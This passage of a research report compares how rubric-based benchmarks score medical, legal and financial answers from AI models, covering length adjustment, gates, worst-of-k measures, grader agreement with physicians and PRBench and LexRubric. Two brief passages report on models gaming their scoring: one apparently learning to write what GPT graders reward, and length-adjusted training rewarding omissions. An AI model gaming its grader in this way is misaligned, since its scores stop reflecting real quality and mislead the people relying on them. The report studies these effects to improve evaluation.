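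Zhao and colleagues found that the slope varies with both the model and the type of scenario. They asked two models for a concise, an ordinary and a detailed answer to each of 406 open-ended questions. On short scenarios that stated the clinical question, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 7.9 points out of 100 for every 1,000 extra characters, while Qwen3.8-Max gained 4.2. On scenarios built from full laboratory reports, they gained 5.2 and 5.7 points respectively. The researchers averaged the four slopes and used the result, 5.75 points, to adjust the scores of all ten models they tested. A single constant will correct too much for some models and too little for others, and they present the adjusted scores only as a check on their main results.

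That length adjustment changed some rankings. On the short scenarios, Kimi-K3 rose from fourth place (0.442) to second (0.456), while Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, which had been second, fell from 0.453 to 0.407. On the laboratory scenarios, the order of the models did not change. Instead of 2,000 characters, Zhao and colleagues used the median length of the ten models' ordinary answers as the neutral point, which was 1,151 characters for the short scenarios and 1,730 for the others. Their materials are in Chinese, where one character holds more meaning than one English letter, so neither their constant nor OpenAI's constants should be applied to replies in the other language.

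The linear length adjustment also gives absurd results for very short replies. OpenAI's formula would give an empty reply 15.7 points out of 100 on HealthBench Hard, close to the 17.8 that GPT-5.3 Instant scored before adjustment. Real replies are rarely that short, but training a model to raise its adjusted score would encourage it to leave things out. Anyone training a model this way should check which criteria it stops meeting as its replies get shorter.

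### Thresholds and gates

HealthBench's formula is additive, so strengths can offset faults. This is hard to avoid because no criterion can add or subtract more than 10 points. In a rubric with 60 positive points, a reply that earns all 60 but makes one error with the maximum penalty still scores 50/60, or 0.83.

In *PRBench*, experts choose a level of severity before the exact weight. They reserve weights of −8 to −10 for errors that make a response "fundamentally invalid, harmful, or unethical", and −1 to −3 for minor flaws and irrelevant tangents. Yet Akyürek and colleagues add up both kinds in the same way, so a response that is invalid by their own definition can still earn most of the points.

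*ClinConsensus*, the Chinese benchmark with 30 equally weighted criteria per case, addresses a different weakness of additive scoring. A reply can collect points for scattered details without covering the case properly. The benchmark's main measure therefore gives no credit to a reply that meets fewer than 10 criteria, and counts upwards from there:

credit = (criteria met − 9) / 21, or 0 if the reply met fewer than 10

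A reply that meets 10 criteria gets 0.05, one that meets 20 gets 0.52 and one that meets all 30 gets 1. The threshold comes from the physicians' answers, which met 10.19 criteria on average. The median was 9, so at least half of those answers would get no credit. This supports the paper's caution that the threshold is an anchor for comparing coverage and not a standard of clinical safety.

The threshold also makes models look worse than a plain average does, even when they pass it. The best score under this measure was 32.9%, while the highest share of criteria met was 52.1%. Most of this difference comes from starting the count at 10, since a model that met 52.1% of the criteria in every case, and so never fell below the threshold, would still score only about 32%. *ClinConsensus* describes the difference as a persistent gap in coverage, but the share of replies below the threshold would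 be better evidence of poor coverage.

Zhao and colleagues use a stricter rule, called a gate, which gives a reply zero if it makes any of the safety-critical errors listed in its rubric, whatever else it gets right. These errors include altering a patient's reported values, misusing an important threshold and treating a test that nobody performed as if it had a result. In law, too, some errors can fail a whole answer.

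We can compare the three methods using a hypothetical longer rubric for the insulin question. It has 30 criteria worth one point each and an 8-point penalty for telling the woman to double her next dose if she misses one. Doubling a dose of insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar. Reply A meets 20 criteria but gives this advice. Reply B meets 12 and reply C meets 9, and neither tells her to double the dose.

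| Method | Reply A: 20 met, dangerous advice | Reply B: 12 met | Reply C: 9 met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, as in HealthBench | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Threshold, as in *ClinConsensus* | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Gate, as in Zhao and colleagues | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Additive scoring gives A and B the same score. The threshold method scores A much higher, because *ClinConsensus* has no penalties for unsafe advice and leaves them to future work. Only the gate ranks A last, as most patients would want.

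A gate is useful only if its list of errors is good. A response that makes a listed mistake loses all its points, even if the mistake would have done little harm in that case, while a dangerous mistake that the physicians did not foresee goes unpenalized. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) accepts pass/fail rules but argues that they must state which outcomes count as failures, because an awkward phrase should not be treated the same as materially incorrect advice. It also recommends keeping the severity of failures visible where severity matters.

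A gate also makes the grader model's mistakes affect the score more. Suppose each rubric lists two critical errors and the grader wrongly reports an error in 2% of its checks. About 4% of replies with no critical error would then get zero. Under additive scoring, each false report would subtract only the weight of one criterion. It would make sense to have a physician confirm each zero, since zeros are usually a small share of the replies.

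The share of replies reduced to zero can be larger than a separate safety score suggests. Besides the gated score, Zhao and colleagues report the proportion of possible penalty points that a model avoided. This averaged 0.955 in the laboratory scenarios, which had 715 criteria for critical errors across 365 scenarios, or about two per scenario. If the penalties were equal and no reply made two errors, triggering the remaining 4.5% of penalties would reduce about 9% of the replies to zero.

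Another option is to report safety separately from the quality score. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, give each model a HealthBench score and a safe rate. The safe rate is the share of the model's replies to a separate set of patient questions that a grader model rated 1 or 2 on a five-point scale of harm. When they trained models with more or less emphasis on safe examples, they could see a trade-off between medical ability and safety that a combined score would have made less clear. But because the two numbers come from different questions, they can't show whether the most informative replies are also the dangerous ones. Reporting both numbers for the same replies, as Zhao and colleagues do, makes it possible to check.

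### The worst of several replies

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a user who asks the same question twice can get a good reply and then a bad one. Worst-of-k reporting measures this by collecting k replies to each question, keeping the lowest score, and averaging these lowest scores over all the questions. When HealthBench's developers did this with 16 replies per question, the worst score could be a third lower than the average, according to the news site TechRound.

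An average can hide this kind of failure. Suppose one model always scores 0.855 on a question about chest pain. Another scores 0.90 in 95% of its replies and 0 in the other 5%, in which it tells the user to rest and wait. Both average 0.855. But if 16 people ask the second model, there is a 56% chance that at least one gets the bad reply, and the expected lowest of the 16 scores is 0.40, compared with 0.855 for the first model.

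*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) used the worst-of-k measure on 60 clinical cases, with ten replies from each model to each case. The worst-of-2 score for a case is the average of the lower scores from every possible pair of replies. With k = 10 there is only one possible group, so the result is the lowest score for each case. At k = 10, the score of MedGPT, a specialised medical model, had fallen by about a third, and those of Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B had fallen by two thirds. Claude 3.7 was below 0.1. These models are now old, and 60 cases is a small sample, but the drops are large enough to show that the quality of one reply is a poor guide to the quality of the next.

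The worst score can only stay the same or fall as k grows, so a worst-of-16 result from one benchmark can't be compared with a worst-of-10 result from another. Grading mistakes also affect the measure. When Hisada and colleagues repeated the grading in their second Japanese study, 7.3% of the verdicts flipped. Among 16 replies of equal quality, the lowest score will often go to the one the grader happened to mark most harshly. Grading the worst replies again would show how much of the drop is due to grading error.

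Other measures depend less on a single reply. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), which is about AI systems that carry out tasks, reports the mean of the worst fifth of runs and the share of runs above a fixed score, as well as the worst case. If the second chest pain model gave 20 replies and exactly one scored 0, the worst case would be 0, the mean of the worst fifth would be 0.675, and 95% of the replies would score above 0.5. The last figure is the easiest to explain to a hospital, but it treats a reply that scores just below 0.5 the same as one that could kill someone.

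The gap between good and bad runs can also grow while the average hardly changes. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) compares systems that receive a question all at once with systems that receive it in pieces over several messages. It ran each setup five times and measured the gap between a typical good run and a typical bad one. Among systems that looked up documents before answering, the good runs remained good in the longer conversations, but the gap grew sharply. HealthBench can't detect this directly because the text of its conversations is fixed and the model writes only the last reply.

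Repeating a question finds failures that happen by chance, but not bad advice that a model gives every time to only a rare kind of patient. Suppose a model gives dangerous replies in 50 of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, and each scores −0.30 where a sound reply would have scored 0.60. The overall score falls by 0.009, less than half the margin of error that Flathers and colleagues report for their 610 conversations. Worst-of-16 wouldn't single out these conversations, because their lowest scores would still be averaged with thousands of others. To find these failures, someone has to sort the conversations by score and read the lowest-scoring ones.

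## Whether grader models and physicians agree

OpenAI tested whether its grader model could stand in for physicians by comparing the two on replies that physicians had already judged. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) gives the fullest account of that test set. The set contains 29,511 cases, each made up of one conversation, one reply and one of the 34 consensus criteria. Of HealthBench's 262 physicians, 186 took part, and they gave 60,896 verdicts of "met" or "not met", usually two per case and never more than five. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time.

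GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians' verdicts. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme of the conversation, so the grader falls within their range. A grader that marked every criterion as met would score about 0.44.

### What "as good as a physician" means

GPT-4.1 therefore agrees with a physician about as often as a second physician would. That is a modest standard, because the physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases. If every case had exactly two physicians, about 23 of every 100 verdicts would be "not met", and for about 11 of those 23, the other physician would have marked the same criterion as met. The physicians' kappa would be about 0.37.

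Borgohain and Mariathas argue that this disagreement limits any grader's score, since no grader can agree with both sides of a split. This limit doesn't fully explain GPT-4.1's result. With two physicians per case, a grader that matched every unanimous verdict and chose at random in the splits would have a macro F1 of about 0.84. Even if some unanimous verdicts arose by chance, GPT-4.1 must sometimes have contradicted physicians who agreed.

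A single measure of agreement also does not show whether a grader is too lenient or too strict. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026), a paper on a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared five graders' verdicts with physicians' verdicts on 6,853 HealthBench cases.

| Grader | Agreement where physicians were unanimous | Agreement on "met" | Agreement on "not met" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 Maverick | 89% | 96% | 45% |
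| Nemotron-253B | 87% | 93% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 82% | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79% | 81% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 72% | 70% | 82% |
| Always "met" | 85% | 100% | 0% |

By the first column, a grader that always answers "met" does better than three of the five real graders. The other two columns show that the five differ mostly in how readily they answer "met". The average of those two columns is between 74% and 76% for every grader except Llama-4 Maverick, at 70%. GPT-5 marked criteria as met nearly 19 percentage points less often than the physicians did. Ren chose gpt-oss-120b, which marked them as met only 3.8 points less often than the physicians.

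A strict grader awards fewer points for good content, but it also deducts fewer points because it is less likely to conclude that a reply contains a fault. Its effect on a model's score therefore depends on how many of the criteria are penalties.

Developers of newer benchmarks have set rules for when a grader is good enough. Zhao and colleagues had three senior physicians judge replies to 159 items and used the majority verdict as the standard. They would accept a grader if its macro F1 was no lower than the bottom quartile of the physicians' own scores, or if its margin of error included the physicians' average. The second condition is easier to meet with a small test, because fewer examples give a wider margin of error.

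*MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of operational planning, has a stricter rule. A grader's agreement with the expert majority, measured by kappa, must be at least as high as the experts' agreement with one another. The grader must also reach an F1 of 0.80 on the criteria that a plan fails. The chosen grader had a kappa of 0.54, against 0.43 among the experts, and an F1 of 0.82. The fixed F1 minimum is useful because the kappa requirement is easier to meet when experts often disagree. However, the test covered only 190 verdicts.

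### Criteria the test left out

OpenAI's test covered only consensus criteria, but most HealthBench criteria are task-specific. Task-specific criteria may be easier to judge because they can be concrete, such as whether a reply mentions a defibrillator. But each criterion's author may have been the only person to check its wording.

Later studies have tested graders on such criteria. *ClinConsensus*, whose rubrics mix shared and case-specific criteria, compared graders with two groups of physicians on 82,500 verdicts. GPT-5.1 had an average macro F1 of 0.759, and a much smaller model trained for the task reached 0.826. All three graders tested agreed more with the group of mostly residents than with the group of mostly fully qualified specialists.

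For *JHealthBench-L*, the Japanese adaptation of 79 HealthBench conversations, Hisada and colleagues had two physicians judge each reply against criteria written for that conversation. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria, with a kappa of 0.51. Scores calculated from the two physicians' verdicts on the same reply differed by 0.235 on average. This difference is larger than the gap between the best and the eighteenth of the 20 models that Flathers and colleagues tested on mental health conversations.

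The study also reports that all nine graders agreed with the physicians' verdicts more than the physicians agreed with each other. The graders' macro F1 ranged from 0.795 to 0.851, compared with 0.756 for the physicians. But this comparison favours the graders, because the researchers measured them against final verdicts, after a panel had settled the physicians' disagreements. Against the same final verdicts, the two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, higher than any grader, though this comparison favours the physicians because the panel started from their verdicts. Together, these results suggest that the best graders came close to a physician. The graders did less well in a smaller check in English, on 52 conversations from OpenAI's test set, where they scored about 0.67 and the physicians 0.73.

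The most capable models were not the best graders. GPT-6.1-Sol ranked last of the nine, and its scores were 0.22 too low on average. Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, ranked first, and it graded better when it answered immediately than when it reasoned at length.

Hisada and colleagues also found criteria in the original HealthBench that nobody could apply consistently. One gives 10 points to a reply that "incorrectly states that the herbal mix cannot definitely cure migraines". The statement is correct, so a literal grader would have to answer "not met", while a grader that guessed what the physician intended might answer "met". Another ends mid-sentence: "Uses heavily technical terms like." Eight of the 79 conversations have a criterion that requires the reply to contain no factual errors, which leaves the grader to check every claim without help. In a rubric for a breastfeeding mother on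 an antidepressant, a reply that suggested skipping a dose without first consulting her psychiatrist could earn 7 points under one criterion and lose 10 under another. About a third of the 67 criteria that reviewers flagged in the study had faults that came from HealthBench itself.

Criteria that combine several requirements cause another problem, because OpenAI tells the grader to answer "not met" if any part is missing, unless the parts are only examples. A reply that meets three of four requirements therefore earns no points for that criterion. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, split such criteria in HealthBench Professional into separate ones that shared the original points, then regraded the same replies. They also split criteria that asked for "at least one of" several things. Scores in the affected conversations moved by up to 15.9 points out of 100, but the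 order of the six models they compared stayed the same.

The graders in that study agreed with one another with kappas of 0.74 to 0.88, well above those of physicians. But graders can agree because they all miss the same thing. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted false statements into answers to HealthBench questions and graded both versions with three models from different families. Each grader scored most of the altered answers no lower than the originals. When the two versions tied, the grader had nearly always given both the same verdict on every criterion. Either no criterion covered the false statement or the grader failed to notice it, and measuring agreement between graders would reveal neither problem.

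### Where the physicians' disagreement comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas tested whether a few unusually harsh physicians caused the disagreements, in which case a benchmark could train or replace them. They divided the variance of the verdicts, a measure of how much the verdicts differ, among its possible sources.

| Source | Share of variance | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians answer "met" more often than others |
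| Criterion | 15.8% | Replies meet some criteria more often than others |
| Remainder | 81.8% | Everything else about the case and the verdict |

Harsh or lenient physicians explain very little of the disagreement. Removing the verdicts of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the share of split cases by only 0.06 percentage points.

The 81.8% is a share of the variance in verdicts, not the share of verdicts on which physicians disagree. It includes real differences between replies as well as disagreement between physicians. If one reply tells the user to call an ambulance and another doesn't, for example, their verdicts ought to differ. Based on the rate of split cases, a rough estimate is that disagreement between physicians judging the same case makes up about 60% of all the variance. On that estimate, roughly a quarter of the 81.8% comes from real differences between replies, and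 the rest from physicians judging the same reply differently.

The researchers also examined which cases caused disagreement. Which criterion was being judged explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the method. A criterion can be hard for a model to meet but easy for a physician to judge. HealthBench's themes and axes, the medical specialty and the length of the reply explained little more. Criteria with more subjective wording had slightly more disagreement.

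Computer models couldn't reliably predict the splits either. A model that used simple features, such as the number of words, scored 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another, which used a numerical representation of the full text, did no better than chance. A benchmark's developers therefore can't use these methods to identify contested cases in advance, and need at least two people to judge a case to find out whether it is contested.

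### Missing information and medical uncertainty

The source of uncertainty in a conversation did make a clear difference to disagreement. Physicians had separately labelled some conversations according to whether the user had left out important information or the medical question had no settled answer. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement on 8,526 cases from these conversations.

| What is uncertain | Cases | Physicians split |
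|---|---|---|
| Information is missing or the wording is ambiguous | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Only the medicine is uncertain | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Nothing | 2,730 | 13.2% |

The odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high when information was missing as when nothing was uncertain. Medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. In a separate comparison, physicians disagreed on 35.3% of cases where the conversation lacked enough context and 25.8% where it had enough.

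Missing context may cause more disagreement between physicians than unsettled evidence does, because each physician has to imagine the missing details. If a user asks whether a new blood test can predict Alzheimer's disease, two physicians can agree that nobody knows yet, and both can check whether the reply admits this. But if a user writes only "My stomach has hurt since yesterday, what can I take?", one physician may picture a healthy student and accept a reply that recommends an antacid, while the other may picture an older man on blood thinners and want the reply to ask about medicines first. The study doesn't test this explanation, but the figures are consistent with it.

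People writing test questions don't need to avoid subjects on which medicine is uncertain, and they can often reduce disagreement by adding the user's age, medicines and symptoms. If a question is meant to test whether a model asks for missing facts, adding them would ruin it, but the writer can make the criterion more precise instead. For example, "asks whether the user takes blood thinners" leaves less for the grader to interpret than "asks for relevant context". The same advice would apply to a legal question that asks about a lease without mentioning the country.

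The three categories explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, but the finding may be more useful than it sounds. If adding information lowered the first group's split rate to that of the third, the physicians would split on 13% of these cases instead of 19%, a reduction of nearly a third. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the missing information caused the whole difference. The comparison doesn't adjust for which criterion the physicians were applying, and judging whether a reply asks the right questions may be harder than judging whether it admits uncertainty.

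The data have two further limits. In 94% of cases, only two physicians gave a verdict, so when they disagreed we can't tell which verdict most physicians would have supported. No physician judged the same case twice, so some of the disagreement may come from physicians who would have changed their own minds on another day. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. For biopsies with atypical cells, a difficult category, the pathologists repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

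### The same benchmark with another grader

Repeating the benchmark with a different grader helps show how much the choice of grader matters. The Inspect Evals version, which runs on the UK AI Security Institute's software, uses GPT-4o-mini as its grader, an older and cheaper model than GPT-4.1. Its results can be compared with the scores OpenAI published in 2025.

| Test | Model | Conversations in the repeat | Published score | Score with GPT-4o-mini |
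|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5,000 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| HealthBench | GPT-4o | 5,000 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| HealthBench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 250 | 0.35 | 0.387 |
| HealthBench | o1 | 250 | 0.42 | 0.398 |
| HealthBench | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 250 | 0.52 | 0.466 |
| HealthBench | o3 | 250 | 0.60 | 0.505 |
| HealthBench Hard | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 250 | 0.02 | 0.205 |
| HealthBench Hard | o1 | 250 | 0.08 | 0.180 |
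| HealthBench Hard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 250 | 0.19 | 0.243 |

In the repeat, low scores rose and high scores fell. On HealthBench Consensus, models failed 8% to 12% of the criteria in the published results, but all three models in the repeat failed about 20%. A grader that makes random mistakes would produce this pattern. If it gave the wrong verdict 15% of the time, a model that meets 10% of the positive criteria would appear to meet 22%, and one that meets 90% would appear to meet 78%. The test would still rank the models correctly, but it would understate the differences between them.

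The sample changed as well as the grader. Using 250 conversations instead of thousands adds sampling error, but the standard errors were only about 0.02, much smaller than the 0.095 fall in o3's score or the 0.185 rise in Claude's score on Hard. These standard errors assume that the 250 conversations were a random sample. An unusually easy selection could have raised all three scores on Hard, but it could hardly explain why Claude's score rose on the full benchmark while Gemini's fell.

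The models also wrote new replies for the repeat, possibly with different settings. Inspect Evals let Claude use up to 16,000 tokens (small pieces of text) for reasoning, and it used a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro because Google had withdrawn the original. It also set the grader's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to 0, while OpenAI had used 0.5.

Other experiments changed fewer things at once. Flathers and colleagues repeated OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4.1 on all 1,000 Hard conversations, with the original grader and settings, and got 0.157, almost the same as the published 0.16. They then had three graders judge the same stored replies from 20 models to their mental health conversations. As a grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave scores 0.109 higher on average than GPT-4.1 did, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's score more than doubled, from 0.125 to 0.273. The three graders still ranked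 the models almost identically.

Changing the grader can also produce a difference as large as Claude's on HealthBench Hard. *MedPsy* (2026), a paper by the developers of two small medical models, reports HealthBench results under three open graders.

| Model and test | CompassJudger-2-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedPsy-4B, HealthBench | 74 | 66 | 51 |
| MedPsy-4B, Hard | 58 | 48 | 29 |
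| MedGemma-1.5-4B, HealthBench | 54 | 48 | 31 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B, Hard | 30 | 25 | 2 |

All three graders rank the paper's five models in the same order on both tests, but the scores depend on the grader. MedGemma earns nearly a third of the available points on HealthBench Hard with one grader and almost none with another. A published score is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the grader, and a company that compares its result with a rival's should use the same model to grade both sets of replies.

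Changing the grader doesn't always change the scores this much. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports scores from GPT-4.1 and o3 for the same set of GPT-5 replies, and they differed by less than 0.01 on each of HealthBench's five axes. Both graders come from OpenAI, which may partly explain the small difference.

Rankings are less reliable when the models were trained on a grader's verdicts. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), researchers trained several models using rubric verdicts from different graders, then scored their replies with GPT-4o-mini and again with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another company. Every model scored lower under GLM-5.3-Flash, by between 0.7 and 5.1 points out of 100. The model trained on GPT-4o's verdicts fell the most. It led a model trained with a Qwen grader by 2.6 points under GPT-4o-mini, but trailed it by half a point under GLM-5.3-Flash. It had probably learned to write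 what GPT graders reward, which only a grader from another family could reveal.

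## What legal and financial benchmarks took from HealthBench

Since 2025, developers of legal benchmarks have largely settled on HealthBench's combination of expert-written rubrics and a grader model. In *SoK*, a survey of how people and models grade written legal answers, Nagl (2026) concludes that task-specific rubrics do the most to bring a grader model's marks close to those of human graders.

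Two benchmarks copied HealthBench closely enough to show which parts of it work in other professions. PRBench, which the data company Scale AI released in November 2025, covers law and finance. LexRubric, which researchers at Tsinghua University and Alibaba published in 2026, covers Chinese law.

### What PRBench copied

PRBench has 600 finance tasks and 500 legal tasks, with 19,356 criteria in total. Its 182 authors are lawyers with law degrees and finance professionals with a master's degree, the CFA qualification for investment analysts or at least six years' experience. Akyürek and colleagues kept HealthBench's conversation format, range of weights and scoring formula. They also gave their grader model, OpenAI's o4-mini, instructions structured much like HealthBench's.

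PRBench also took the idea of a Hard subset from HealthBench, but made it less selective. HealthBench Hard contains a fifth of the HealthBench conversations, while PRBench's Hard subset is the half of its tasks on which the 20 models in the original study did worst. The top scores first reported on the Hard subset were 0.39 for finance and 0.37 for law, both by GPT-5 Pro. The top scores on all the tasks were 0.51 and 0.50. A model that scored 0.37 on the Hard legal tasks and 0.50 on all the legal tasks must have averaged about 0.63 on the easier half, so the low Hard scores partly reflect how the researchers chose the tasks.

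Unlike HealthBench, PRBench uses only user messages written by its experts, who drew on questions they had put to chatbots or heard from clients. The user is an expert in 74% of the finance tasks and 53% of the legal ones, so the benchmark tests how well a model assists professionals more than how well it advises the public.

### What PRBench changed

PRBench's rubric writers choose one of six severity levels, which cover both merits and faults, before setting a criterion's weight. A criterion is critically important, worth 8 to 10 points, if a response that misses it would fail to answer the question. It is important, worth 4 to 7, if it improves a response that would be acceptable without it, and slightly important, worth 1 to 3, if it is optional. The levels give the weights a shared meaning, because two lawyers who disagree about whether a point deserves 8 or 9 still agree that it is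 critically important.

One of the published legal tasks shows how hard these definitions are to apply. A lawyer's client in New Hampshire faces a felony wiretapping charge because he filmed, with sound, a police officer who had searched his house without a warrant. The lawyer asks for the best defence before trial. More than half of the positive criteria in the rubric are marked as critically important, so by the benchmark's definition an adequate response has to do more than ten things. Three of these critical criteria, worth 8 points each, reward almost the same argument, that the officer could not expect his words to stay private, although the experts had instructions not to repeat a requirement.

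Every task also went through more review than a typical HealthBench rubric. A second expert read and edited it, and software checked whether the criteria followed the writing rules. An independent expert then judged whether each criterion was accurate, relevant and well constructed, and accepted 93.9% of them. That still leaves about one disputed criterion per task, since the average task has between 17 and 18. Because this last step only assessed criteria that were already written, it couldn't reveal a requirement that the author forgot.

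Akyürek and colleagues encouraged the experts to hint at the jurisdiction, meaning the country or state whose law applies. Their tasks cover 114 countries and territories, and 47 US states and territories. In the wiretapping task, the words "In New Hampshire" identify the relevant statute, and the rubric gives 5 points for noting that it differs from the one in Massachusetts. Without the hint, the criteria would have to be vague enough to fit any state. The HealthBench data support this approach, since physicians disagreed about twice as often when the user had left out important information. But real clients often don't mention which law governs their problem, and a task that supplies the jurisdiction can't test whether the model would have asked for it.

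The categories changed the most. PRBench has 11, four of which apply to both law and finance: practical utility, handling uncertainty, supplemental insight and instruction following. HealthBench's single accuracy axis becomes three categories in law. Legal accuracy covers stating the right rule, application of law to the facts covers what the rule means for the client, and procedural correctness covers deadlines, forms and court rules. A response can correctly say that a tenant has 14 days to object to an eviction notice, but count from the wrong day and tell the tenant to send the objection to the wrong office.

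The most distinctive new category in finance is process transparency and auditability, which rewards a response for giving the formulas, steps and sources another professional would need to reproduce the result. An auditor can't approve a company's valuation from the final number alone, whereas someone with a burn can follow the advice to cool it for 20 minutes without knowing where the figure comes from. Finance also has a category for disclosing regulatory risks, and law has a similar one for ethical risks and the limits of the advice.

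PRBench has no equivalent of HealthBench's communication axis. This probably matters little, since the best models on LexRubric earn more than 90% of the points for clarity and structure. Instead of using HealthBench's themes, experts labelled each task with the decision the user faces, such as which court to use, and with its economic effect, such as avoiding a fine. A law firm could use these labels to check whether a model is better at explaining a rule than at planning a negotiation.

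### Agreement between experts, and current scores

To test the grader, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts judge replies by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 tasks. The experts agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.59. Agreement with the experts was 0.60 for both o4-mini and GPT-4.1, and 0.54 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers chose o4-mini because it was cheaper than GPT-4.1.

These figures look much better than the kappa of about 0.37 between HealthBench's physicians, but most of the difference comes from the mix of verdicts. According to Scale Labs, the company's leaderboard site, the two experts gave the same verdict 79.6% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the physicians. PRBench's kappa and raw agreement together imply that its verdicts were split about evenly between "met" and "not met", while HealthBench's physicians answered "met" 77% of the time. With HealthBench's mix,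 80% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.44. Lawyers and finance professionals therefore seem to agree on whether criteria are met slightly more often than physicians do.

That is still useful in law, where people who grade whole answers can differ widely. Nagl describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 people marked each script using a model solution but no points scheme. The highest and lowest marks for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average, on an 18-point scale.

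By early December 2026, the best score on PRBench's legal tasks had risen to 61.2 out of 100, achieved by Muse Spark 1.3, according to Scale Labs. Claude Fable 5.1 had 58.8 and Gemini 4 Neon had 57.7. These scores should be compared with the original study's 0.50 on all 500 tasks, not its 0.37 on Hard, because the site lists GPT-5 Pro at 49.9, which matches the 0.50. In an October snapshot of the site, Muse Spark 1.3 also led in finance with 59.5, compared with 0.51 in the original study.

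Newer models do not always score higher on PRBench. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 43.1 on the legal tasks, while the much older GPT-5 scored 49.0. Shorter replies might explain some of the gap, because OpenAI now rewards brevity in its own health scores and PRBench does not adjust for length.

Other developers have started to use the Hard subsets. *PoTRE* (2026) presents a system that combines several agents running on DeepSeek's model. The system scored 0.35 on the finance subset, compared with 0.31 for the best single agent. *Thomson* (2026), a report on another developer's models, uses the legal subset with PRBench's grader and instructions. However, it describes raising negative scores to zero before averaging, which can give the same replies a higher score than PRBench's procedure would.

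### How LexRubric's experts wrote their rubrics

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) started *LexRubric* with more than 50,000 real questions about Chinese law. They filtered these for qualities such as difficulty and practical value, and rewrote some that were unclear. Legal experts also wrote new questions in the style of the national judicial exam. The benchmark has 473 consultation tasks and 176 exam tasks.

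Rewriting a question makes it easier to grade, but it also does part of the lawyer's job. In *PLawBench*, a set of 850 questions about Chinese law, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead deliberately included vague requests, emotional accounts and missing facts, because a lawyer has to find the legal problem in such material before solving it.

For each LexRubric task, experts wrote a reference answer and then the rubric. Several of them drafted criteria independently and then merged them, so no rubric depends on one person's preferences. The weights run from −10 to +10, as in HealthBench. The grader, Qwen3.6-27B, gets instructions that closely follow OpenAI's, but Chen and colleagues added a line stating whether the criterion is negative.

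LexRubric has 12,337 criteria in six categories, including reasoning and logic (34% of criteria), legal accuracy (32%) and completeness (12%). HealthBench has no axis for reasoning, and completeness accounts for 39% of its criteria. A legal answer's grade therefore depends more than a health answer's on showing how the law leads to the conclusion, and less on covering everything useful.

### HealthBench's seven themes in legal form

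Before writing individual rubrics, the LexRubric experts agreed on eight consensus standards. Each describes a situation that recurs in legal questions, divides it into cases and sets out what a good answer does in each. These standards guide the people who write criteria, whereas graders apply HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria directly to responses. Seven of the eight standards correspond to HealthBench's themes.

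| HealthBench theme | LexRubric standard | How well the idea translates |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency referrals | Emergency legal procedure guidance | Partly: the danger is often a deadline, which varies by case |
| Context seeking | Information seeking | Well, although clients may hide facts |
| Global health | Cross-jurisdiction adaptation | Poorly: another country's law can reverse the answer |
| Health data tasks | Legal document handling | Partly: a legal document can change someone's rights |
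| Expertise-tailored communication | Communication customisation | Well |
| Responding under uncertainty | Responses under uncertainty | Partly: some of the uncertainty is about what a judge will decide |
| Response depth | Response depth and legal reasoning | Well, but the reasons are part of the answer |
| None | Ethics and safety | New |

A reply can tell someone who finds a neighbour unresponsive to call an ambulance, even if the cause is unknown. Someone who has received a court summons also needs to act quickly, but the right action and the deadline depend on the court and the type of case. "See a lawyer" is the nearest equivalent to calling an ambulance, but the lawyer may not have an appointment until after the deadline. A useful criterion has to name the step and the date, so its author must look up both. LexRubric's standard suits law well because it separates clear emergencies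 from conditional ones, such as a letter that is urgent only if it arrived more than a week ago.

The global health theme changes the most. A doctor who moves from Kenya to Canada will treat many of the same diseases with different resources, but a lawyer who makes the same move has to learn different law. When Hisada and colleagues adapted HealthBench criteria to Japan, most individual verdicts stayed the same. A Chinese legal rubric would transfer much less well to another country, because many of its criteria require the answer to cite a particular article of the Civil Code.

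The cross-jurisdiction standard distinguishes questions that name the applicable law, questions that depend on the applicable law but don't name it, and questions for which it doesn't matter. The second kind is the most useful test, since a model that assumes a country without saying so may base its whole answer on the wrong law. LexRubric can't test this broadly because it concerns Chinese law. Only 20 of its 649 tasks belong to the group that includes cross-border compliance.

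Asking for missing information is much the same skill in medicine and law, except that clients more often have a reason to hide it than patients do. A client may, for example, leave out an email that weakens their case. Shi and colleagues built the consultation part of PLawBench around this problem. Each criterion in that part covers a decisive fact that the user has left out and the model should ask about.

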